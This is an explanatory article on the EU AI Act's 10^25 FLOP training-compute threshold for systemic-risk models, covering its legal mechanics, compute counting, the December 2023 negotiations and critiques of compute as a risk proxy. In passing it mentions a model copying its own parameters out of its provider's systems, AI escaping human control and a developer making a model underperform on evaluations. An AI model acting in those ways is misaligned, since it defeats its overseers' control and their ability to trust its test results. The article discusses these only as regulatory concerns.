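# The EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and its critics

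## What does the 10^25 FLOP threshold do?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and are stricter for riskier uses. A separate chapter covers the models inside those products. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change* that the original plan covered only applications, and that the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022 led policymakers to cover the underlying technology as well.

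The chapter applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its "provider", wherever it is based. Providers must generally keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

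Providers have further duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The term covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, that have a significant impact on the EU market or on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale through products built on those models. In practice, whether a model belongs in this class depends mostly on the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

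The threshold is an amount of training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines as the total number of operations a computer needs to perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. This is a total for all of training, whereas the similar abbreviation FLOPS, which chip makers use, means operations per second.

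### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The legal test is a model's capabilities, and training compute serves as evidence of them. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Showing this directly would require benchmarks and other technical tools. Under paragraph 2, however, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators agreed on this figure in December 2023, and the Commission can change it without new legislation. It was still 10^25 in the text as consolidated to 27 July 2026.

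The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises on enforcement. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training compute (or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. So the Commission could designate a fairly small model because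 it has very many users or can act with little supervision.

In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or comply with the safety duties unless it has designated their model. Without a designation, then, whether a provider has these duties depends in practice only on training compute. Read literally, the Act is broader, because a model below the threshold that has high-impact capabilities would meet the legal test without any decision by the Commission.

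### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

A provider whose model crosses the threshold has to report it. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows two weeks from when the model meets the requirement or from when it becomes known that it will. Developers usually know in advance, because a large training run needs months of planning and reserved computing hardware, so they have a rough figure for its compute before it starts.

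The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (final version, 18 July 2025) give the details. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the provider still has to track its actual and expected compute use in case the total later exceeds the threshold.

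A provider can try to rebut the presumption by submitting arguments, together with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" does not pose systemic risks despite its training compute. The natural argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results, along with details of the architecture, data and training methods. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider presumably has a better chance with a model trained on 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than with one trained on 10^26.

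A provider cannot contest the classification by pointing to safety measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission considers these a way of managing a risk that still exists. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition and continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

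A provider whose model has been designated can ask the Commission for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. In that case, the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

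### What the extra duties are

Article 55 adds four obligations to the ones that all providers of general-purpose models share:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of it;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
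- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft, leaks and unauthorised access.

The risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include attacks or accidents with nuclear, chemical or biological materials, AI that escapes human control, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights. The similarly broad incident duty covers serious security breaches, and the guidelines expressly include a case in which a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's systems.

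Open-source developers also lose exemptions when a model crosses the threshold. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence, with public parameters and no monetisation, is normally exempt from the documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative there. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

Most providers show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. According to Bertuzzi, most leading Western AI companies have signed it, with Meta the notable exception. A company that does not sign must explain to the AI Office how it complies by other means and can expect more requests for information.

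### Counting the operations

All of this depends on an estimate that the provider makes itself. For the usual kind of language model, the guidelines offer a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and running it backward to work out how each parameter should change takes about four.

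A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is a little under two thirds of the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

nearly four times the threshold. The formula treats size and data alike, so the smaller model could also cross the line without growing at all, by training on about 24 trillion tokens. One caution is that the rule assumes a dense model, in which every parameter works on every token. Some models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and for those Epoch AI counts only the active fraction.

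Providers may instead calculate compute from their hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. In one of the guidelines' examples, a small language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

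Either way, the European Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes accurate to within 30%. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

### What goes into the total

The Act refers to cumulative compute, which includes more than the main training run. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. They should also count the compute used to produce synthetic data (training examples generated by another model), unless that data is publicly accessible. This includes discarded examples, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 should count the compute for all 100.

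This can matter for models near the threshold. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had used the 405-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best trillion as part of its training data. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 10 trillion tokens would take about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used for training would bring the total to about 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

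The guidelines leave several things out:

- evaluations and safety testing that do not improve the model;
- failed or exploratory experiments whose only product is what the staff learned from them;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during fine-tuning;
- the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

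The last exclusion is probably the most consequential. A developer can use far more than 10^25 FLOP on a large model and distil it into a small one, and the small model's total will not include the compute used on the large one.

The Commission uses a lower compute threshold to help judge whether a model is general-purpose at all. Its indicative criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. That amount of compute is typical of a model with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The consultation draft had a different figure, which changed because the Commission dropped several smaller models from its reference examples that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research. A model can meet the criterion without being general-purpose,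 or be general-purpose without meeting it. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

Many companies adapt models trained by others, but the guidelines make few of them responsible for the result. As an indicative rule, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model above, that means further training on more than about 5.2 trillion tokens, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. A modifier who exceeds the applicable limit with a systemic-risk model takes on the notification duty and the Article 55 duties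 for the modified version. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would exceed the limit for now.

Everything the original provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as the same model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name.

### Dates and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models that were on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, so a new release may also fall under the later deadline.

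For the first year, the Commission could accept or reject rebuttals and designate models, but it could not punish anyone. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, get access to a model to test it, require measures to reduce risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission said it prefers to start with technical talks with providers and to use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

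Providers can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

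## How did negotiators arrive at 10^25 in December 2023?

The positions that the Parliament and the Council adopted before negotiating the Act's final text contained no compute threshold. The Council's, from December 2022, covered general-purpose systems only if they might be used for high-risk purposes. The Parliament's, from June 2023, placed duties on every provider of a "foundation model", then the usual term for a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December deal, the idea of a FLOP threshold entered the debate late.

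### Two tiers without a number

The institutions worked out their differences in trilogues, closed negotiations in which the Commission also takes part. At the trilogue of 2–3 October 2023, the Commission suggested a two-tier compromise. All foundation models would follow practices such as documentation and testing, and some would also need evaluations or outside audits. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) gives this account second-hand, from a newsletter that relied on the news outlet Contexte.

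On 17 October, Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states, circulated a paper of possible compromises, which the Brussels news outlet Euractiv obtained. Spain proposed a category of "very capable foundation models". The idea won broad support at the next trilogue, but negotiators had not settled how to decide which models belonged in it. ORCG's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a proposal from outside the negotiations, recommended training compute as the starting point. Google (2023) called compute criteria unsuitable in an October paper, so the idea of using compute was evidently in circulation by then.

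On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this as the first real example of a compute threshold. The 10^26 figure had already appeared as an example of a possible threshold in a prominent July 2023 paper on regulating frontier models. President Trump later revoked the order.

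### Resistance from the three largest countries

On 7 November, Euractiv reported that the presidency had drafted obligations for foundation models, with a special class for "high-impact" ones. The Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, shared a counter-draft with their colleagues the next day. At this point, negotiators were arguing about which obligations should apply to the top tier.

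France, Germany and Italy then challenged the whole approach in a joint paper, asking for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of what they called "untested norms" (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act update*, 2023). They wanted the law to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the negotiations for Euractiv, reported that the three governments did not want to hold back European start-ups such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The Parliament was united in demanding binding rules. Its members thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful models and leave the whole burden on smaller companies.

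The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers but applied them to "general-purpose AI models", and it introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk. The three governments got a version of the codes they had asked for, but as part of a binding law.

By 28 November, the draft presumed that models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP had high-impact capabilities. This threshold, misprinted as "10~26", appeared in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the presidency to the member states' ambassadors. A model could also qualify if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

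The dispute continued. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, described the negotiations as stalled on 1 December. The ambassadors were due to discuss the presidency's text that day, and Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support it.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

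The figure had fallen tenfold by the time of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft whose file name dates it to 6 December. Several other provisions had changed as well:

| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above which the presumption applies | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | Enough to qualify a model automatically | A factor in case-by-case designation |
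| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Duty of adversarial testing | No separate duty | Only models with systemic risk |
| How the Commission changes the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |

The last row reflects a disagreement between the institutions. The presidency preferred implementing acts because they give member states more say, but it told the ambassadors that it would have to make some concessions to the Parliament. A delegated act lets the Commission itself amend limited parts of a law. The Commission can use one to raise or lower the threshold.

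No public document identifies who proposed reducing the number or gives their reasons. The December draft marks its edits against a second version of a "Commission compromise proposal", which suggests that Commission staff did the drafting. They may have been writing down what another party asked for, so this does not show that the Commission wanted the lower figure.

The other edits suggest that the negotiators lowered the threshold so that the top tier would include some models from the start. No known model had used 10^26 FLOP, so under the November draft only models with enough business users would have qualified automatically. Once the negotiators dropped that route, a 10^26 threshold would have left the tier empty until the Commission designated a model or developers trained much larger ones. The negotiators had also moved the duty to evaluate models into that tier, so at first nobody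 would have had to evaluate anything. This is an inference from the two drafts, and the negotiators may have had other reasons.

The decisive trilogue began on 6 December. After 22 hours, the negotiators had a provisional agreement on the most powerful models but were still far apart on police use of AI, and they called a recess. That day, Euractiv reported that under a compromise document it had seen, models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would automatically count as systemic. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarised that report on 7 December. If the date on the compromise document is right, the 10^25 threshold was already in writing on the first day of the session. The institutions reached agreement on the whole Act on 8 December.

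### Why 10^25?

The European Commission justifies the threshold by saying that it should capture the most advanced models. The obvious test is to compare 10^25 FLOP with the compute used to train the leading models of December 2023.

The best count from December 2023 is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules than those under negotiation. It put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over twice the eventual threshold. It counted ten models above 10^24, from six companies. Two of these were above 10^25, GPT-4 and a model from the American start-up Inflection that it marked as unconfirmed, and none were above 10^26.

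Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December, the day the trilogue began. Epoch AI later estimated the largest of them, Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. At the time, even specialists were unsure whether Gemini exceeded it. Hacker (2023), a law professor commenting on the deal on 9 December, thought only GPT-4, "potentially Gemini" and perhaps one or two other models exceeded 10^25. He considered the threshold too high.

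These are all outside estimates, because neither OpenAI nor Google had published its model's training compute. They broadly support the Commission's explanation. The threshold was somewhat below the leading models, which makes sense when nobody outside the companies knew the true figures. GPT-4 would have fallen below the threshold only if the estimate of its compute was more than double the real value. The presumption could also reach models a little behind the best, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have used less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute.

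However, this explanation does not single out 10^25, since a threshold of 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 would also have captured GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A preference for round numbers would explain the choice, because among the powers of ten, 10^26 would have captured no models and 10^24 would have captured ten, several of them well behind GPT-4. Wanting a round number that covered the leading models is probably most of the reason, but no official has published a calculation that arrives at 10^25.

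Other official statements are more general. The European Commission (2023) said after the deal that negotiators had "carefully calibrated" the rules on models to avoid excessive burden. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, the part of the preamble that deals with thresholds, requires them to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. More than one number could meet that standard.

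The range under discussion seems to have been very wide. Shortly before the final trilogue, The Future Society wrote that people were debating figures from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. The bottom of that range is a hundredth of the Commission's current 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the same range but cites The Future Society, so there is only one source for it. Neither names the people behind the lower figures, and the two drafts above contain only 10^26 and 10^25.

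Negotiators may have copied 10^26 from the US order, since the figure appeared in the European draft four weeks later, but in both texts it could have come from the July paper. The US threshold triggered a duty to report, and no known model had reached it, so it mainly gave the government notice of the next generation. The final European threshold was lower because it triggered duties to evaluate models and reduce their risks, and negotiators wanted those duties to cover existing models.

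Another possible explanation is that negotiators chose 10^25 to protect European companies, but the evidence for this is mixed. The Future Society found six companies with models above 10^24, and none was European, so a 10^24 threshold would also have spared Mistral and Aleph Alpha in December 2023. The higher threshold could only have helped them with future models. That may well have mattered to the French and German governments, which were concerned about whether these companies could catch up with American ones.

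Cost was a weaker argument for the higher figure. The Future Society estimated that complying with the Parliament's June text, the strictest version under consideration, would cost about €1 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP, or 0.42% of a total investment of €234 million. At 10^24 FLOP the share was 1.34%, and the organisation recommended binding requirements from that level. These percentages are small partly because the investment includes buying the chips and paying staff for a year. The Commission puts the cost of training a model at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros, and €1 million would be a few per cent of that.

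The threshold soon looked less generous to European developers. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compared the two figures by the price of a training run. He thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that Mistral had done so with its Mistral Large model, and he predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had expected when it drafted the law.

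France had already tried to reopen the deal in January 2024, when it looked for enough allies to win concessions or block the text. But Germany decided to support the Act and Italy chose not to oppose it. The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the Act on 2 February. France agreed "with strict conditions", and Bertuzzi reported that one condition was a reassessment of the threshold and criteria for systemic risk.

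## Is training compute a reasonable sign of systemic risk?

The case for using compute starts from scaling laws. Researchers have found that a language model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting text, falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more compute to train it. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more dangerous things and because more people come to rely on them.

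Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out this chain in *Training Compute Thresholds* and called compute a "very crude" proxy for risk because all three links are imperfect. In a simple linear model where each link has a correlation of 0.8 (a made-up figure), the correlation between compute and risk falls to 0.8^3, or about 0.5.

The link between compute and loss is the best established. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) stressed that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities. Programming skill has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concluded that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

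### Compute measures an input, not harm

Google objected to using compute as a measure of risk before the Act contained a threshold. In an October 2023 paper for EU negotiators, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, it called compute, training data and user numbers "unsuitable to determine risk" because none of them captures what a model produces. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests that examine the finished car rather than how it was made. In its example, two developers use the same amount of compute, but their models pose very different risks because only one developer checks its data for bias and errors and keeps testing its model for safety.

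A practical difference between cars and AI models weakens the crash-test comparison. Regulators can ask for a crash test of every new car model, but thorough testing of an AI model takes experts a lot of time, and there are far too many models to test them all. Regulators therefore need a way to choose which models to test. The Act uses compute for this, and Article 55 then requires the tests. Both models in Google's example should be in scope, because outsiders cannot tell which one came from the careful developer until someone tests them. Google also conceded that suitable benchmarks were not yet established and that capabilities are not the same as risk.

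A broader version of the objection is that harm depends on how society uses a model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, compared the Act with financial regulation, where systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down through the connections between its parts. By that standard, the threshold may miss a small AI system that critical infrastructure depends on and catch a huge model that few people use. They also doubted that discrimination or false information becomes systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

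They are probably right about where much of the harm will come from. But their objection is mostly to the Act's definition, which limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models. Even a perfect test of capabilities would also miss the small system. The Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply regardless of the model's training compute, and Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should too.

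### Capability can come from elsewhere

Google also argued that compute tracks capability only while the model's architecture, training method and data stay the same. Hooker developed this argument in detail, noting, for example, that developers who remove duplicates and poor-quality text from their data can get the same performance from less training. She cites a public leaderboard of open models, where the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

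These figures are weaker evidence about compute than they seem, because they concern model size. Compute also depends on the amount of training data. An 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter one if it trains on 22 times as many tokens. The comparisons are also between older and newer models, so they partly reflect gains in algorithmic efficiency.

The threshold only has to catch the most advanced models, not rank every model correctly. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a Transformer article written when GPT-4 was current, acknowledged that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones but argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A model that matched the best ones with less than 10^25 FLOP would be a much more serious problem for the threshold than a small model that outperformed some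 larger ones.

Distillation is one way to produce such a model. A large "teacher" model generates answers or worked reasoning, and a smaller "student" model learns from them at a fraction of the cost. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) thought this helped explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek got very high performance from its V3 and R1 models quickly and fairly cheaply. They expected the smaller model to inherit risks from the larger one, even if its own compute is below the threshold. Amazon and Microsoft, which have a commercial interest in the rules, were among the paper's supporters, though the conclusions are the authors' own.

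How the Act treats a distilled model depends on who distills it. Meyers and colleagues read the Commission's guidelines as treating a student model as part of its teacher model if the same provider makes both. On that reading, a provider cannot escape its duties by distilling its own large model, even though the guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. If another company distills the model, the student counts as a separate model and may well fall below the threshold.

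New architectures could have a similar effect. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the American firm Cravath, gave the example of Griffin in their 2026 commentary *Beyond FLOPs*. Griffin is a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. At equal size, that means less than a sixth of the compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worried that a developer might stop training just short of a threshold to avoid regulation, and release a more error-prone model as a result.

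A model can also improve its answers by doing more computation when it responds to a user, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and picking the best. At about two operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP to write 100 tokens and 1.4 × 10^15 to write 10,000. The longer response may be far better, but the extra computation does not count towards the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches obligations to the computation a model does when responding.

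Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this objection. They cited estimates that enhancements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute, so an enhanced model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match an unenhanced one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. But developers of the largest models use the same techniques, some of which work better on larger models, so the ranking of models by capability should mostly stay the same. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin for future improvements.

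They wrote this in mid-2024, shortly before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so their confidence that the order would hold is somewhat less persuasive now. They also recommended counting only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. The Act also counts later training, which looks like the better choice now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to teach models to reason.

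Computation at answer time is less of a problem for models already above the threshold, since evaluators can let a model reason at length when they test it. The problem is mainly in deciding which models to test. Even so, *Beyond Training* describes training compute as a useful first screen.

### Is any exact line arbitrary?

Hooker complained that no policy had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number, and the Commission's explanation indicates only roughly where the threshold should be. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a companion to Hooker's essay, contrasted compute thresholds with those in medicine and aviation, such as the cut-off for low birth weight and limits on the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles near airports. Good evidence connects those thresholds with harm, but no comparable evidence shows that risk rises sharply at 10^25 FLOP.

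A single compute threshold can also treat different kinds of model unfairly. Hooker noted that multilingual models need extra compute for each language, so a threshold may penalise developers who try to serve more people. This is a problem for the EU, which has 24 official languages.

Hooker proposed a moving threshold that would cover roughly the top 5–10% of each year's models on a set of measures. She compared it to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves with wages. A moving threshold would keep up with the technology, but the percentage would be as much a matter of choice as 10^25 is. A developer would also struggle to know before training whether its model would be covered, since that depends on what its competitors release.

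Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, thought the threshold was too high, but did not call it arbitrary. He wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24 FLOP by delegated act so that it would cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which he thought already showed systemic risks. He was also willing to base even stricter rules on compute, and suggested banning the open release of high-performing models at around 10^23 FLOP. Lowering the threshold to cover GPT-3.5 fits poorly with the Act's legal test, though, because GPT-3.5 did not match the most advanced models once GPT-4 existed. Covering it would also have required a broader definition of systemic risk.

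Heim and Koessler described choosing a threshold as a trade-off. In mid-2024, they estimated that the most advanced models were trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold above that range would apply only to future models and might miss risky existing ones. A threshold of 10^24 would leave a wide safety margin but would require many developers to evaluate models that turned out to be harmless. The EU's threshold of 10^25 falls between these two options.

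This kind of arbitrariness is a weak objection on its own, because almost any legal limit could be set slightly higher or lower, and a clear number has advantages. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn dislike FLOP counts but still want bright-line rules, because a qualitative test with many parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change the number.

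### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's defence accepts much of this criticism. They claim only that compute is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, for six reasons:

- It correlates with capabilities, and through them with risk.
- Developers can calculate it cheaply, as a single number.
- It is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute while using the same methods gets a less capable model.
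- Developers can estimate it before training, early enough to protect a model against theft while they are still building it.
- Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data.
- It tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies and academics.

They estimated that the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. These figures assume cheap chip rental, leave out staff and experiments, and fall as chips improve.

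They then proposed that stricter rules should rely on more precise measures. A crude measure should trigger cheap or reversible requirements, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. Costly, lasting restrictions should depend on a more precise one, such as the test results. Similarly, American environmental regulators first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

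This answers Hooker's main objection fairly well. A filter can be useful even if it often misclassifies individual models, as long as its mistakes are easy to correct.

### Does the Act use it that way?

Notification, evaluation and incident reporting suit a threshold used as a filter. The duties to reduce risks and to secure the model go further, and they bind the provider as soon as the model crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler thought this acceptable if codes of practice tied the required measures to the results of evaluations. The duty to reduce risks already varies to some extent with those results, since a provider that finds few risks has little to reduce. But the classification is all or nothing. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) criticised this as a departure from the proportionality that is supposed to guide the rest of the Act.

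Correcting a wrong classification is harder than the filter argument assumes. Heim and Koessler expected that a provider could drop the extra duties if its evaluations showed the model posed no systemic risk. The Commission's later, stricter guidelines instead require the provider to show that its model is less capable than the best models.

The Commission can designate risky models below the threshold, but it has to find them first, and their providers normally have no duty to notify it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes ESM3 as a candidate for designation. ESM3 is a biology model that took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold designed for chatbots is a poor guide to their risk. But before designating ESM3,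 the Commission would have to accept that it is general-purpose, and the Commission's indicative criterion for that covers models that generate text, speech, images or video.

Meyers and colleagues inferred from the difference between the two procedures that lawmakers worried more about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a harmless one. That preference is defensible, but it makes the threshold more than a first filter. Meyers and colleagues expected the threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience, because few companies make such models and officials could assess each one individually.

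### What could replace compute?

Heim and Koessler rated the main alternatives. The ratings are their own first-pass judgements, not measurements:

| Measure | Link with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
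| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Capability evaluations, including the benchmarks that Google wanted, measure what the Act is concerned with more directly than compute does. But small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's results, and testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. A company could also choose favourable tests or deliberately make its model underperform. The biggest difficulty is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Evaluations are therefore better suited to the second step, after a compute threshold has been used to select the models to examine.

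Effective compute adjusts training compute for improvements in method by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. This would address some of Hooker's objections, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure performance for this purpose, and Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use it yet.

Meyers and colleagues favoured user numbers as a simple alternative. The number of people exposed matters whatever technology a model uses, and they thought it easier to measure and harder to manipulate than compute. The EU's Digital Services Act already places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model's users are harder to count than a platform's, though, because one model may run inside thousands of other companies' products. Google also pointed out that a few users in critical positions can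 matter more than millions of casual ones. Someone could also steal a model before its release, when it has no users.

Some American states also use financial thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers models that exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs, as well as models distilled from them. California's law uses 10^26 FLOP and reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These conditions protect small companies, but spending and revenue are even weaker signs of danger than compute. A fixed dollar amount also buys more compute every year. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and it would buy twice as much once prices halved. New York's distillation rule addresses a gap in the EU's count, but enforcing it requires evidence of where a model's training data came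 from, which may be hard to get if a developer copied a competitor without permission.

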